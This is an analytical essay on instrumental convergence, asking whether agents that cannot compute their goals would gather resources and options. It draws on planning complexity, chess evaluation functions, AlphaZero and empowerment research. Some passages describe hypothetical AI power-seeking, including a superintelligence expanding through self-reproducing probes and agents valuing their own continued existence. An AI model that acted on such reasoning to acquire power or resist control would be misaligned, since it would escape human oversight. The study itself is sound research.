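# Acquiring resources and power when a goal is too hard to compute

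## The argument, its terms and a small example

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. The means are mostly resources (matter, energy, money, computing time) and options, which are the outcomes the agent can still bring about. Resources and options make up most of what people mean by power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

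The idea comes from the study of artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, explained that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost every goal, even a chess robot's. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

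Bostrom mainly had in mind a superintelligent agent, which is far better than any human at finding ways to achieve its goals. But an agent may have a goal and be unable to work out how to reach it. An easy and sensible response might then be to gather resources, keep its options open and wait for an opportunity. If so, even goals that are too hard to compute lead to power-seeking. Whether this is right depends on exactly what the agent cannot compute and whether its ability to compute will ever improve.

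### Agents as tractable as their goals

Besides his claim about means, Bostrom made a claim about ends, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allowed for some weak constraints, such as a very simple system lacking the memory to hold a complicated goal, but he didn't limit how hard the goal could be to pursue.

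Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, limits its claim to tractable goals. The weak form of the thesis is that for any such goal there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent need be no more twisted or inefficient than the goal requires, so agents are "as tractable as their goals". For example, an agent that wants paperclips has to estimate how many paperclips would result from a given policy (a rule that fixes an action for each state) and search for a policy with a high estimate. People could do both well enough if somebody paid them by the paperclip, and Yudkowsky bases a test on this. Whatever a person, or a superintelligent version of that person, could work out for a large enough fee, an agent that wants the same result for its own sake could work out too. His example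 of a goal that fails the test is making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero, which nobody would know how to do for any fee.

The precondition does not rule out an agent with an intractable goal, meaning a goal for which finding good actions, or judging outcomes, would take more computation than the agent will ever have. Such an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent about everything else but would be bad at achieving its goal. A goal is not intractable just because the best way to achieve it can't be computed. Nobody can compute the very best way to make paperclips, for example, but many good ways are obvious.

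Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, also by Yudkowsky, applies the same restriction to the question of which strategies different goals share. He imagines taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, treating each as a utility function (a rule that assigns a score to every outcome), and keeping those that meet three conditions. The score must be computable, computing it must take a realistic amount of time, and the scores and the effects of policies must be regular enough for a realistic search to find policies with high expected scores. A type of strategy counts as convergent if the best findable policies seem to fall within it for at least 90 per cent of the remaining functions, a threshold he says is arbitrary. The count excludes intractable goals from the start, so a separate argument is needed to establish what an agent with such a goal would do.

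### The premises

The separate argument runs as follows.

1. The agent cannot compute which actions would serve its final goal well.
2. It can tell that certain means serve many ends, its own probably among them.
3. It expects to know more, or to be able to compute more, later on.
4. The means cost less than they are worth to it.
5. So it acquires them.

Premise 1 does not support the conclusion by itself, because an agent that knows nothing has as much reason to stay idle as to accumulate money. The premise also covers three rather different situations.

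The agent may have no way to find the means to its goal. A thief at a combination lock will know he has succeeded when the door opens, but he cannot work out the number. Or the agent may have no way to judge outcomes. With the hash goal, it could bring about one state of the universe after another and never learn which of them had scored. Or the agent may not know what its goal is, like an executor with a sealed will who could easily carry out most of the likely instructions but has not read them. Yudkowsky's conditions deal with finding means and judging outcomes. An agent that doesn't know its own goal can satisfy all of them, since the goal itself may be easy.

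The remedies also differ, which matters for premise 3. More computing time helps the thief. It helps an agent that cannot judge outcomes only if the agent might one day have a computer large enough to do the calculation. Extra hardware does not help the executor, who needs to open an envelope.

### Why exact planning fails

Planners normally can't find the means to their goals, and a standard result shows that this difficulty arises even in very simple settings. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied problems in which a state is a list of conditions, each true or false. Actions have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and postconditions, which are the changes the action makes to the list. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to one that meets the goal conditions.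 Thirty conditions already allow more than a billion states, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Bylander proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

A program can find out whether a plan of at most N steps exists without using much memory. It tries every possible halfway state, checks each half of the plan the same way, then each quarter, and so on, storing only about log N states at a time. The difficulty is the number of halfway states it must try. Computer scientists usually assume that no method avoids this kind of work in the worst case, though Bylander pointed out that nobody had proved it. The difficulty remains even when actions have at most two preconditions and two postconditions, their effects are certain, and the agent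 knows everything about its starting position. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still starts from Bylander's result and investigates a case it left unsettled, in which each action has a single precondition and a single effect.

All this concerns the worst case, and heuristics handle many particular problems efficiently. But Bylander's remark that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations" applies to every real agent, so real agents must use other methods.

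### Telling which means are useful

One way agents manage is by making partial plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power. The agent searches until it has used up a budget of states, carries out a partial plan towards a promising state found on the way, and then plans again from there. A state is promising if the cost of the path so far plus the estimated remaining distance to the goal is low. This rule does not favour resources. In one example, an agent pursuing a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem, when it should have collected two more keys, and the plan fails irreversibly.

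An agent short of computation can therefore waste its resources as easily as hoard them. Recognizing that keys are worth collecting also takes computation, and premise 2 in effect assumes that this step needs little of it while the rest of the problem needs a lot.

Sometimes it can be shown that identifying a useful intermediate state takes little computation, even when finding the best plan is hard. In the blocks world, an old test problem in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which as far as anyone knows makes it infeasible for large problems. Yet, as Bylander observes, an agent can always unstack every block and then build the required stacks from the table up. Having all the blocks on the table is a good intermediate state whatever the final arrangement, and an agent can know this before it has planned the remaining steps, or even before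 it knows which arrangement it will have to build.

General positions may also suit an agent whose picture of the world is faulty. A commenter on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to early theorems on power-seeking, compared the world to a network of points and paths. An agent at a point with routes to nearly everywhere can still find detours if a few paths are lost, whereas a direct route to one destination fails if the agent's map is wrong in a single place. The reply was that gaining power is "a good heuristic" for an agent that can compute policies only in the neighbourhood of its current state.

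Outside tidy problems, the agent has to rely on experience of what tends to help. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes two people on their way to an airport, one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money lets her adapt to trouble she did not foresee. Similarly, a computer science degree helps someone who wants a job in technology and doesn't know which firms will be hiring. But money is not much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a doctorate in finance will not get anyone a part in a Hollywood film. Whether a means is worth having depends on the goal and on what else the agent can do. An agent with very little idea of what its goal requires can therefore be confident only in the most general means, such as staying in existence and being able to think for longer.

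The essay *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence* offers a broader defence of premise 2. To choose the policy with the highest expected score, an agent would have to compute a maximum and an average that are both intractable in practice. Workable agents therefore break their tasks into subproblems that recur across tasks, and acquiring and keeping power is a subproblem of a great many tasks. A reader objected that factoring large integers and winning at Go have no subgoals in common. The reply was that both need a lot of computing power. This seems fair, but it also shows that very different tasks have few means in common.

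### Left or right

A small example makes the remaining premises exact. An agent at a fork can go left to a single end-state, or right to a junction where it can choose any one of three others. It cannot turn back. Each of the four end-states has some value to the agent between 0 and 1. As far as the agent can tell from the fork, the values are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number in that range.

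Suppose first that the agent will be able to judge the end-states when it reaches the junction, but not before. Left is worth 1/2 to it, the average of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Right is worth the average of the best of three such numbers. All three fall below a given x with probability x³, so the average of the largest is

∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The agent goes right, every time, and would pay up to 1/4 to be allowed to.

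Now suppose the agent will never be able to judge the options. If it goes right, it will have to pick blindly at the junction, and a blind pick is worth 1/2, the same as going left. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two directions and will give up nothing to go right, even though right offers three options and left offers one. An agent that assigns probability p to being able to judge the options on arrival values going right at 1/2 + p/4, so at p = 1/10 it would give up as much as 1/40 in value to go right.

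The same pattern appears when the agent has trouble finding the means to its goal. Suppose exactly one of the four end-states contains a prize worth 1, and the agent has no idea which. If it can inspect the three doors at the junction before it goes through one, going right succeeds with probability 3/4 and going left with probability 1/4. If it cannot inspect them, it has a 1/4 chance of finding the prize whichever way it goes.

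The agent's willingness to pay is a special case of a well-known result. I. J. Good's 1966 theorem shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal. The value can be zero, however. Bostrom notes that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions, and this is true of most of what an agent might learn if it can never judge outcomes. Information is also usually not free. Bostrom's illustration is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there, and then digests part of its own brain.

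Each additional option adds less value than the one before. If n end-states lie beyond the junction, and the agent can judge them all on arrival, the average value of the best is n/(n+1). The second option therefore adds 1/6 to the junction's value, the third 1/12 and the tenth only 1/110. An agent that had to give up 1/50 in value for each additional option would stop at six. More options also help only if their values can differ. If the three end-states on the right were certain to share a single value, the junction would be worth only 1/2.

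So the argument alone does not show that an agent would accumulate resources without limit. The effort of acquiring more would also have to fall as the returns fell, and Bostrom thinks it would for a technologically mature superintelligence. Once such an agent could build self-reproducing space probes, it could acquire more resources with almost no effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use them to build computers and calculate better ways of managing that planet. This is about as direct a link between hard calculation and resource acquisition as the literature contains. He adds that agents without such technology may often find expansion not worth any investment, and that competitors may already have taken the available resources.

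A means can be useful without being the best option. Yudkowsky remarks that a $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* describes a case where even extra power can be a poor choice. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still go to college afterwards. Going to trade school first keeps all three careers open. But a student whose best career requires college gains nothing from trade school, and if each career is equally likely to be the best, this is true of two students in three.

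### Whose ignorance

The student in this last case knows what she wants, and only someone trying to guess which school she will choose is uncertain. We can view the fork the same way. If the agent knows all four values from the start, it heads for the best end-state. An onlooker who knows none of the values considers each of the four end-states equally likely to be the best, so he should expect the agent to go right with probability 3/4.

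The number 3/4 means something different in each case. For the agent that had to wait until the junction to judge, 3/4 was the value of going right, and it always went right. For the onlooker, 3/4 is the probability that an agent that has already decided will go right. A quarter of the time that agent goes left, because it strictly prefers left. The first case is agent's uncertainty, in which the agent does not know which outcomes or actions serve its goal. The second is observer's uncertainty, in which the agent knows but someone predicting its behaviour does not.

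Levinstein and Rushing make nearly the same distinction in terms of power. An agent has goal robust power when it can reach a fixed goal however events turn out. It has goal agnostic power relative to an observer who does not know its goal but judges that it would probably get what it wanted anyway. Levinstein and Rushing think an AI with goals would predictably seek the robust kind, but they find it much less clear whether it would go on to seize resources that matter to humanity. For example, someone who wants a hundred thousand Twitter followers could become famous for something else, get rich and pay people to follow, write scathing tweets, or take over the world and force people to follow. The best choice depends heavily on what that person is good at.

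The argument from intractable goals requires the agent to be uncertain and to have some prospect of reducing that uncertainty. The best-known formal result on the subject, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), is a theorem about agents that already follow an optimal policy, so the uncertainty in it is the observer's.

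## Chess programs: counting pieces and moves when checkmate cannot be computed

A chess program can detect checkmate, but from most positions it can't compute which moves lead there. Its goal is exact and never changes, so its uncertainty about which move to make comes from the limits of its computation.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why a computer cannot calculate perfect play in practice and proposed an alternative. Chess has no element of chance and no hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. To find out which, a machine would have to follow every line of play to its end. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰. At a million variations a second, choosing the first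 move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years.

Some games are much easier to compute than chess. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and a short calculation shows who is winning. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11) are an example. A machine that follows this rule plays perfectly without needing to favour large piles or positions with many available moves. Chess programs need a general measure of a good position only because nobody has found such a rule for chess.

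### Shannon's formula

Shannon's program looks a few moves ahead, stops, and gives each position it has reached a score. His example of a scoring formula was

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m.

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w is for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward or isolated pawns), and m is for legal moves. A positive score favours White.

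Pieces are resources and legal moves are options, so the formula consists almost entirely of things a bounded agent would value if the argument is right. Each legal move counts for 0.1 of a pawn, a figure Shannon described as a rough estimate. The formula also includes the goal itself through the king, which Shannon gave a value larger than all the other terms together so that checkmate would outrank everything else.

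The program chooses a move by assuming that White will aim for the highest final score and Black for the lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions. Evaluating them at a microsecond each would take more than 16 minutes.

So the search has to stop early. If it stops halfway through an exchange of queens, White is briefly a queen ahead and the score is meaningless. Shannon wanted the program to follow checks, captures and threats until the position was quiet, and only then apply the formula.

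A program that had the rules and the goal but no such measure would play terribly. Shannon played a few games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and he generally checkmated it within four or five moves.

### A position scored by hand

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d3, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. (The letter gives the column, counted from White's left, and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn.

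The kings, queens and rooks cancel out. Black's extra pawn counts −1 for White. That pawn is isolated, meaning that Black has no pawn on a neighbouring column to protect it, and this gives White back 0.5. White has 38 legal moves: 24 with the queen, 6 with the rook, 2 with the king and 6 with the pawns. Black would have 34 if it were Black's turn, so mobility adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The total is

−1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1,

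which is about level, with a trace of advantage to Black.

White can force checkmate in two moves. White's queen moves to d8, giving check, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the queen with the rook. White's rook then recaptures on d8, and Black's king cannot escape because its own pawns block it.

A program that stopped searching after Black's reply would never play this, because White is then a queen and a pawn down, with 20 legal moves to Black's 41, and the formula gives −11.6. A program that looked one move further would play it. Shannon's rule about quiet positions would also let the shallower program find the move, because Black's rook is attacked and undefended after the capture, so the search has to continue. He wrote that a machine of this type "will readily sacrifice a queen" if the gain comes within its computing limits.

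### Does mobility go with winning?

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, studied the value of mobility in master games from the 1910s to the 1930s. In 78 games that ended decisively by the 40th move, the eventual winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and the gap widened as the games went on.

He then took 380 games in which neither side had won material by the 20th move. He measured the value of a type of position by subtracting Black's wins from White's and dividing by the number of games, which gives a figure between −1 and +1. He put White's advantage in mobility, M, on a scale with the same limits. The results lay close to a straight line:

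value = 0.086 + 1.658M.

With equal mobility, White still had a small edge of 0.086. An extra pawn at the 20th move was worth 0.27 to White, and by the formula a mobility advantage of about 0.11 was worth the same. Only 98 of 350 sampled games had a material advantage by the 20th move, so a program would have to rely on smaller differences for much of a game.

Mobility was still a weak predictor. Sorting games at random into wins, draws and losses produced 89 points of error per hundred games, which is what one gets by counting one point for confusing a win with a draw and two for confusing a win with a loss. Ranking the games by mobility at the 20th move reduced the error to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. No measure could have removed all the error, since players often throw away won positions. Slater estimated from the world champion Alexander Alekhine's notes on tournament games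 that the players' own errors accounted for about 40 points.

Slater thought mobility was fundamentally connected with winning, because checkmate leaves the opponent with no legal moves. Stalemate does too, but it is a draw. He concluded that a program might play tolerable strategic chess by maximising its mobility relative to its opponent's, and speculated that the same idea would apply to many other games, "from draughts to war".

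In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing all had reservations. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful sign of who stood better in normal play, but denied that this made it wise to aim for mobility. By the same reasoning, he said, someone who studied the laundry of men in various positions in life might conclude that the way to get ahead was to send many shirts to the wash each week. Slater replied that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before other signs of strategic advantage, so it is more likely a cause of that advantage than a result of it.

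The timing doesn't settle the matter, because good development of the pieces could produce both, with mobility appearing first. Slater's figures also came from masters who were not trying to maximise their legal moves. A program that did try would reach positions that rarely occur in master games. For example, bringing the queen out early adds many legal moves, but teachers warn beginners against it because the opponent gains time by attacking it. Shannon's formula limits this problem by giving mobility a small weight relative to material and leaving tactics to the search.

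### Games the program has never met

Researchers in general game playing write programs that receive the rules of a game shortly before playing it. The programs have no weights tuned for that game and no master games to learn from. Mobility, the number of legal moves available, is attractive here because a program can compute it from the rules alone. It is the simplest of a family of measures that includes empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes.

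*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) compared such measures across 695 board games. All were turn-based games for two or more players, who could see the whole position. Each program searched to a depth of only two, scored positions by a single measure, and played against programs that used the others. Every measure also had a reversed version, which gave higher scores for less of the quantity.

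| What the program preferred | Average win rate | Games in which it alone did best |
|---|---|---|
| More pieces | 62.1% | 181 |
| More legal moves | 57.8% | 65 |
| Nothing (every position scored 0) | 48.5% | 0 |
| Fewer legal moves | 43.6% | 13 |
| Fewer pieces | 39.9% | 12 |

So when a program knows nothing about a game and does almost no search, preferring resources or options is a better starting point than having no preference. Preferring resources worked better than preferring options. Neither advantage is large, especially since some of the opponents used reversed measures.

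In 25 of the games, a preference for fewer pieces or fewer moves beat everything else. One would expect this in losing chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A program can recognise such a game with little computation because the rules state the goal. Stephenson and colleagues trained a model to choose a measure from the description of each game. With this small amount of information about the goal, its choices had an expected win rate of 71.0 per cent, against 62.1 per cent for always choosing material, the best all-purpose measure.

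Many general game players do without such measures. They simulate large numbers of games to the end and favour the moves that led to the most wins. They still can't compute the best move, but they can estimate it from the results of these games.

### What more computation changed

Shannon took his piece values from human experience, but AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, had to find its own. It began with the rules and random play, and learned only from the results of games against itself. It trained a neural network to suggest moves and predict who would win, and used the network to guide its search.

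*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tracked the network over a million training steps. At each stage, the researchers tried to reproduce its predictions from a few human concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and mobility, king safety and threats at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values had settled near those in chess books. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied sample games before seeing any of these results. He thought the network had a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and lost games through bad exchanges, but understood material well by 32,000.

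A system rewarded only for the result of the game therefore learned to value resources first and options soon after. This is good evidence for premise 2 of the argument, that an agent can tell which means are useful long before it can solve its problem. However, the system needed a great many finished games to learn this.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated what each piece was worth in the trained program's games. It fitted a simple model that predicts a game's result from only the differences in the number of each kind of piece. With a pawn set at 1, the model gave 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, close to Shannon's 3, 3, 5 and 9. These values summarise AlphaZero's games, and the program does not use them when it plays.

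Piece values also change with the rules. When researchers let pawns move sideways and retrained AlphaZero, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92. A program that still used the values from standard chess would give up far too many pawns for pieces.

Engines have since moved further from fixed piece values. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the leading engine Stockfish has used no hand-written evaluation since version 16.1, and a neural network now scores the positions its search reaches. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each piece contributes to Stockfish 17's score by removing pieces one at a time from positions in grandmaster games and recording how the score changed. They trained a model on about 12 million of these values. For a black bishop on the same square in two different games, the model predicted a value of about 4.5 pawns in one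 and 9.5 in the other.

Knights and bishops typically came out near their usual values, but a rook was worth only 3.77 pawns and a queen only 5.14. Tang and colleagues suggest that the values are low because Stockfish's scores now follow the chances of winning. A side that has lost a knight is probably losing already, so losing more material changes its chances less. If they are right, material has diminishing returns in chess, much as extra end-states did at the fork.

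### Sacrifices and the depth of search

A chess program gives up material whenever it finds that doing so wins, and the further it searches, the more of these cases it finds. If material were its final goal, more computing power would instead make it better at keeping material.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, allows a fairly direct comparison because its network can choose a move without search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network ranked first after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final layer replaced it with a wrong one. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. When the researchers weakened the network's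 response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

Search had an even stronger effect. On the same puzzles, the search Leela uses in training spent an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move. Very little search would usually have been enough, because in 97 per cent of cases the network predicted a better result after the winning move than after the move it had chosen.

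Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because the network failed on them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 88.6 per cent without any search. The habit they found is also closer to caution than to a preference for material. But the pattern is the same as in the hand-scored position, where a rule that is sensible on average counts against the queen sacrifice and a slightly longer calculation favours it.

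Chess programs rely less on proxies such as piece and move counts as they search deeper, but any search that stops before the end of the game still needs some way to score the positions it reaches. In a quiet position with no win in range, a program of Shannon's type only tries to gain pieces, available moves and a sound pawn formation. Stronger programs usually still take material, and generally don't give it away more freely, because it usually helps them win.

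### Where counting goes wrong

Counting pieces works in chess because people, and later programs, adjusted the pieces' values to fit the results of a very large number of games. Shannon described the maxims of good play as generalisations from experience with "a kind of statistical validity", and thought each probably had counterexamples. An agent that pursues a goal nobody has pursued before has no such results to draw on. It would have to borrow its estimates from other goals, as the general game players do, and those estimates will sometimes be misleading.

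Chess is also played against an opponent. Every term in Shannon's formula is a difference between the two sides, so capturing a knight is worth as much as having an extra one. Players gain pieces only by promoting pawns, so one side gets ahead in material mostly by removing the other's pieces. All 695 games in the comparison of general measures had opponents as well. These games are evidence that having more than a rival helps, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that has no rival.

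Having moves available can even be a disadvantage. In one example, White has just a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has just a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. Each side has one isolated pawn and five legal moves, so Shannon's formula gives 0. Yet whoever has to move loses, because all five moves are king moves that abandon the pawn. Chess players call this zugzwang. At the fork, extra options were at worst useless, but here a player would do better to stay put, which the rules forbid.

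Shannon showed that if players could pass, White could always get at least a draw from the opening position. Either White has a winning move there, or White can pass and leave Black facing the same position in mirror image, also without a winning move. Nobody has proved this for ordinary chess, where players must move.

People built these programs so that material never replaces checkmate as the goal. Shannon set the king's value above everything else, and AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result of the game. Without the king term, Shannon's program would go on winning pawns while its own king was in danger. Material had no value to AlphaZero beyond helping it win, as its play showed in a chess variant that let players capture their own pieces. It occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning and could win without her. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*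 attributes this to AlphaZero having no incentive to win quickly.

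## Empowerment: agents that score states by what they could do next

Every program in the last section had an opponent and rules that defined winning. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, considers agents that have neither, starting from a problem in biology. An animal's actions ultimately matter for its survival and reproduction, but no animal can work out how a step to the left will affect the number of its descendants. Evolution can't have prepared it for every case either. *Empowerment*, published by the same researchers that year, points out that populations are small and a single mistake can be fatal, so death alone seems to provide too little feedback.

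They suggested that organisms might use the number of different things they could do next as a stand-in for a goal they cannot evaluate. They wrote that an agent that doesn't know what to do should, as a rule of thumb, choose actions that lead to more status, money, power and control. This is very nearly the argument from intractable goals, proposed as a theory of behaviour.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the research that followed, illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They seem to decide this with a quick test of how prepared they are, instead of imagining their whole lives with and without a corkscrew and comparing the results.

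The survey describes empowerment as local, universal and task-independent. It is local because an agent can compute it from what its own actions would do over the next few steps, and universal because one definition covers a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a robot. It is task-independent because no goal or reward enters the calculation, whereas Turner's POWER averages over many reward functions. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but the experiments so far do not settle whether they do.

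### Counting distinguishable futures

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later observations. Channel capacity comes from information theory, which Shannon had founded shortly before he wrote about chess. Let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent observes after the last of them. Then

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

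H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the agent will observe. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions it took. The difference is how much information the actions carry about the observation. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all ways of choosing the actions, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it will do.

An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it observes the same result after each of them. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives the agent one bit of empowerment. A switch that does the opposite of what the agent intended one time in ten gives it 0.53 bits. A lamp that flickers at random gives it none, however many patterns the lamp produces.

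In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

For example, an agent on a five-by-five grid observes its own position. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If it walks into the outer wall, it does not move.

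| Steps | Possible action sequences | Cells in reach from the centre | Cells in reach from a corner | Empowerment at the centre | Empowerment at a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3.70 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 625 | 25 | 15 | 4.64 bits | 3.91 bits |
| 8 | 390,625 | 25 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 4.64 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. Looking two steps ahead, it walks to the centre of the grid and stays there. If the thing it needed were in a corner, this rule would not take it there. Salge and colleagues concede more generally that such an agent will not seek out a goal state that offers few options.

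Empowerment also leaves out a separate premise of the argument, that the agent will later be able to tell which options are good. In the fork from the first section, the junction on the right has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the single end-state on the left has none. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore always goes right, even if it will never be able to judge the end-states.

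The measure also overvalues large numbers of options. Doubling the number of options always adds one bit, whether from 3 to 6 or from 300 to 600. But at the fork, going from 3 to 6 would raise the junction's value from 0.75 to 0.86, while going from 300 to 600 would raise it only from 0.997 to 0.998. An agent guided by empowerment would keep collecting options long after additional ones had stopped being worth much to it.

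### What such agents do

In their first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an unbounded grid, where it could reach 61 cells in five steps from anywhere, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits. Adding a fixed box blocked some paths and lowered empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. A box that the agent could both push and perceive raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of the agent's position and the box's. A box that it could push but not perceive made no difference. The same formula produced all these results, without anyone telling the agent which boxes were useful and which were obstacles.

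Empowerment can reward useless abilities, however, because it counts any effect an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature that lives in complete darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment and eyes used up resources, the creature would lose its eyes. But if it could produce a flash that its own eyes detected, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if flashing did it no good.

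A maze provided better evidence that the local calculation is informative. In a maze of 100 cells, the agent could reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, depending on where it started. With a horizon of ten steps, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with a short average distance to every other cell. An agent should wait in one of these cells if it will need to reach another cell but doesn't yet know which. This relation may not hold in other environments, because anything important beyond the horizon has no effect on the score. Salge and colleagues report that nobody has worked out when it holds.

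Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, applied empowerment to a standard control theory problem, balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The programmer normally sets the goal of keeping the pole upright, but here the agent's only goal was to maximise its empowerment. The survey counts pole balancing among the measure's successes. Presumably this works because the agent can still tip an upright pole in either direction, but has little control once it has fallen.

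An agent that maximises empowerment keeps its options open but may not use them. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed an agent on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. A source might be empty, and the agent could find out only by going there. It lost a unit of energy with every step it took without finding food, and at zero it could no longer move. Agents that maximised the variety of their future actions travelled between the two sources, while agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed around one. The corners are the worst cells in the table above, but staying near food helps preserve empowerment here because an agent without energy has no options anywhere.

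Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let an agent rebuild its surroundings in a world of blocks modelled on Minecraft. The agent altered the terrain to survive hazards and then to make more of the world accessible. Agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an agent acquiring power over its environment without any further goal.

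### What it costs to measure power

Comparing two states by their empowerment can take a lot of computation, even though the argument from intractable goals treats gathering power as the easy option when the goal is too hard to compute. The agent has to work out what it could do from each state, and with five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps. In the small grid, a program can avoid nearly all of this work by merging sequences that end in the same cell, because there are only 25 cells. Merging helps much less if the agent can also rearrange the blocks, since every arrangement is a new state. In the block world, the agent had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences. Noise adds more work, because each sequence then leads to a distribution of outcomes, and an iterative algorithm has to find the best mixture of sequences.

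Measuring power exactly over a long horizon is no easier than planning, so an agent without enough compute to plan can't do it either. Bylander's theorem concerns whether an agent can reach one particular kind of state, and a program that could count all the reachable states could also be used to answer that question.

An agent can approximate its empowerment by trying a random selection of action sequences and counting the different states they reach, as Salge and colleagues did in the block world. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) explains that this goes wrong when the way to a large new region is narrow, like a bridge. Suppose crossing the bridge takes five particular moves in a row. With 12 actions to choose from, one random sequence in 248,832 begins with those moves, so a sample of 10,000 sequences will miss the bridge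 about 96% of the time. Random sampling is therefore least reliable for finding the rare, specific steps that would increase an agent's power most.

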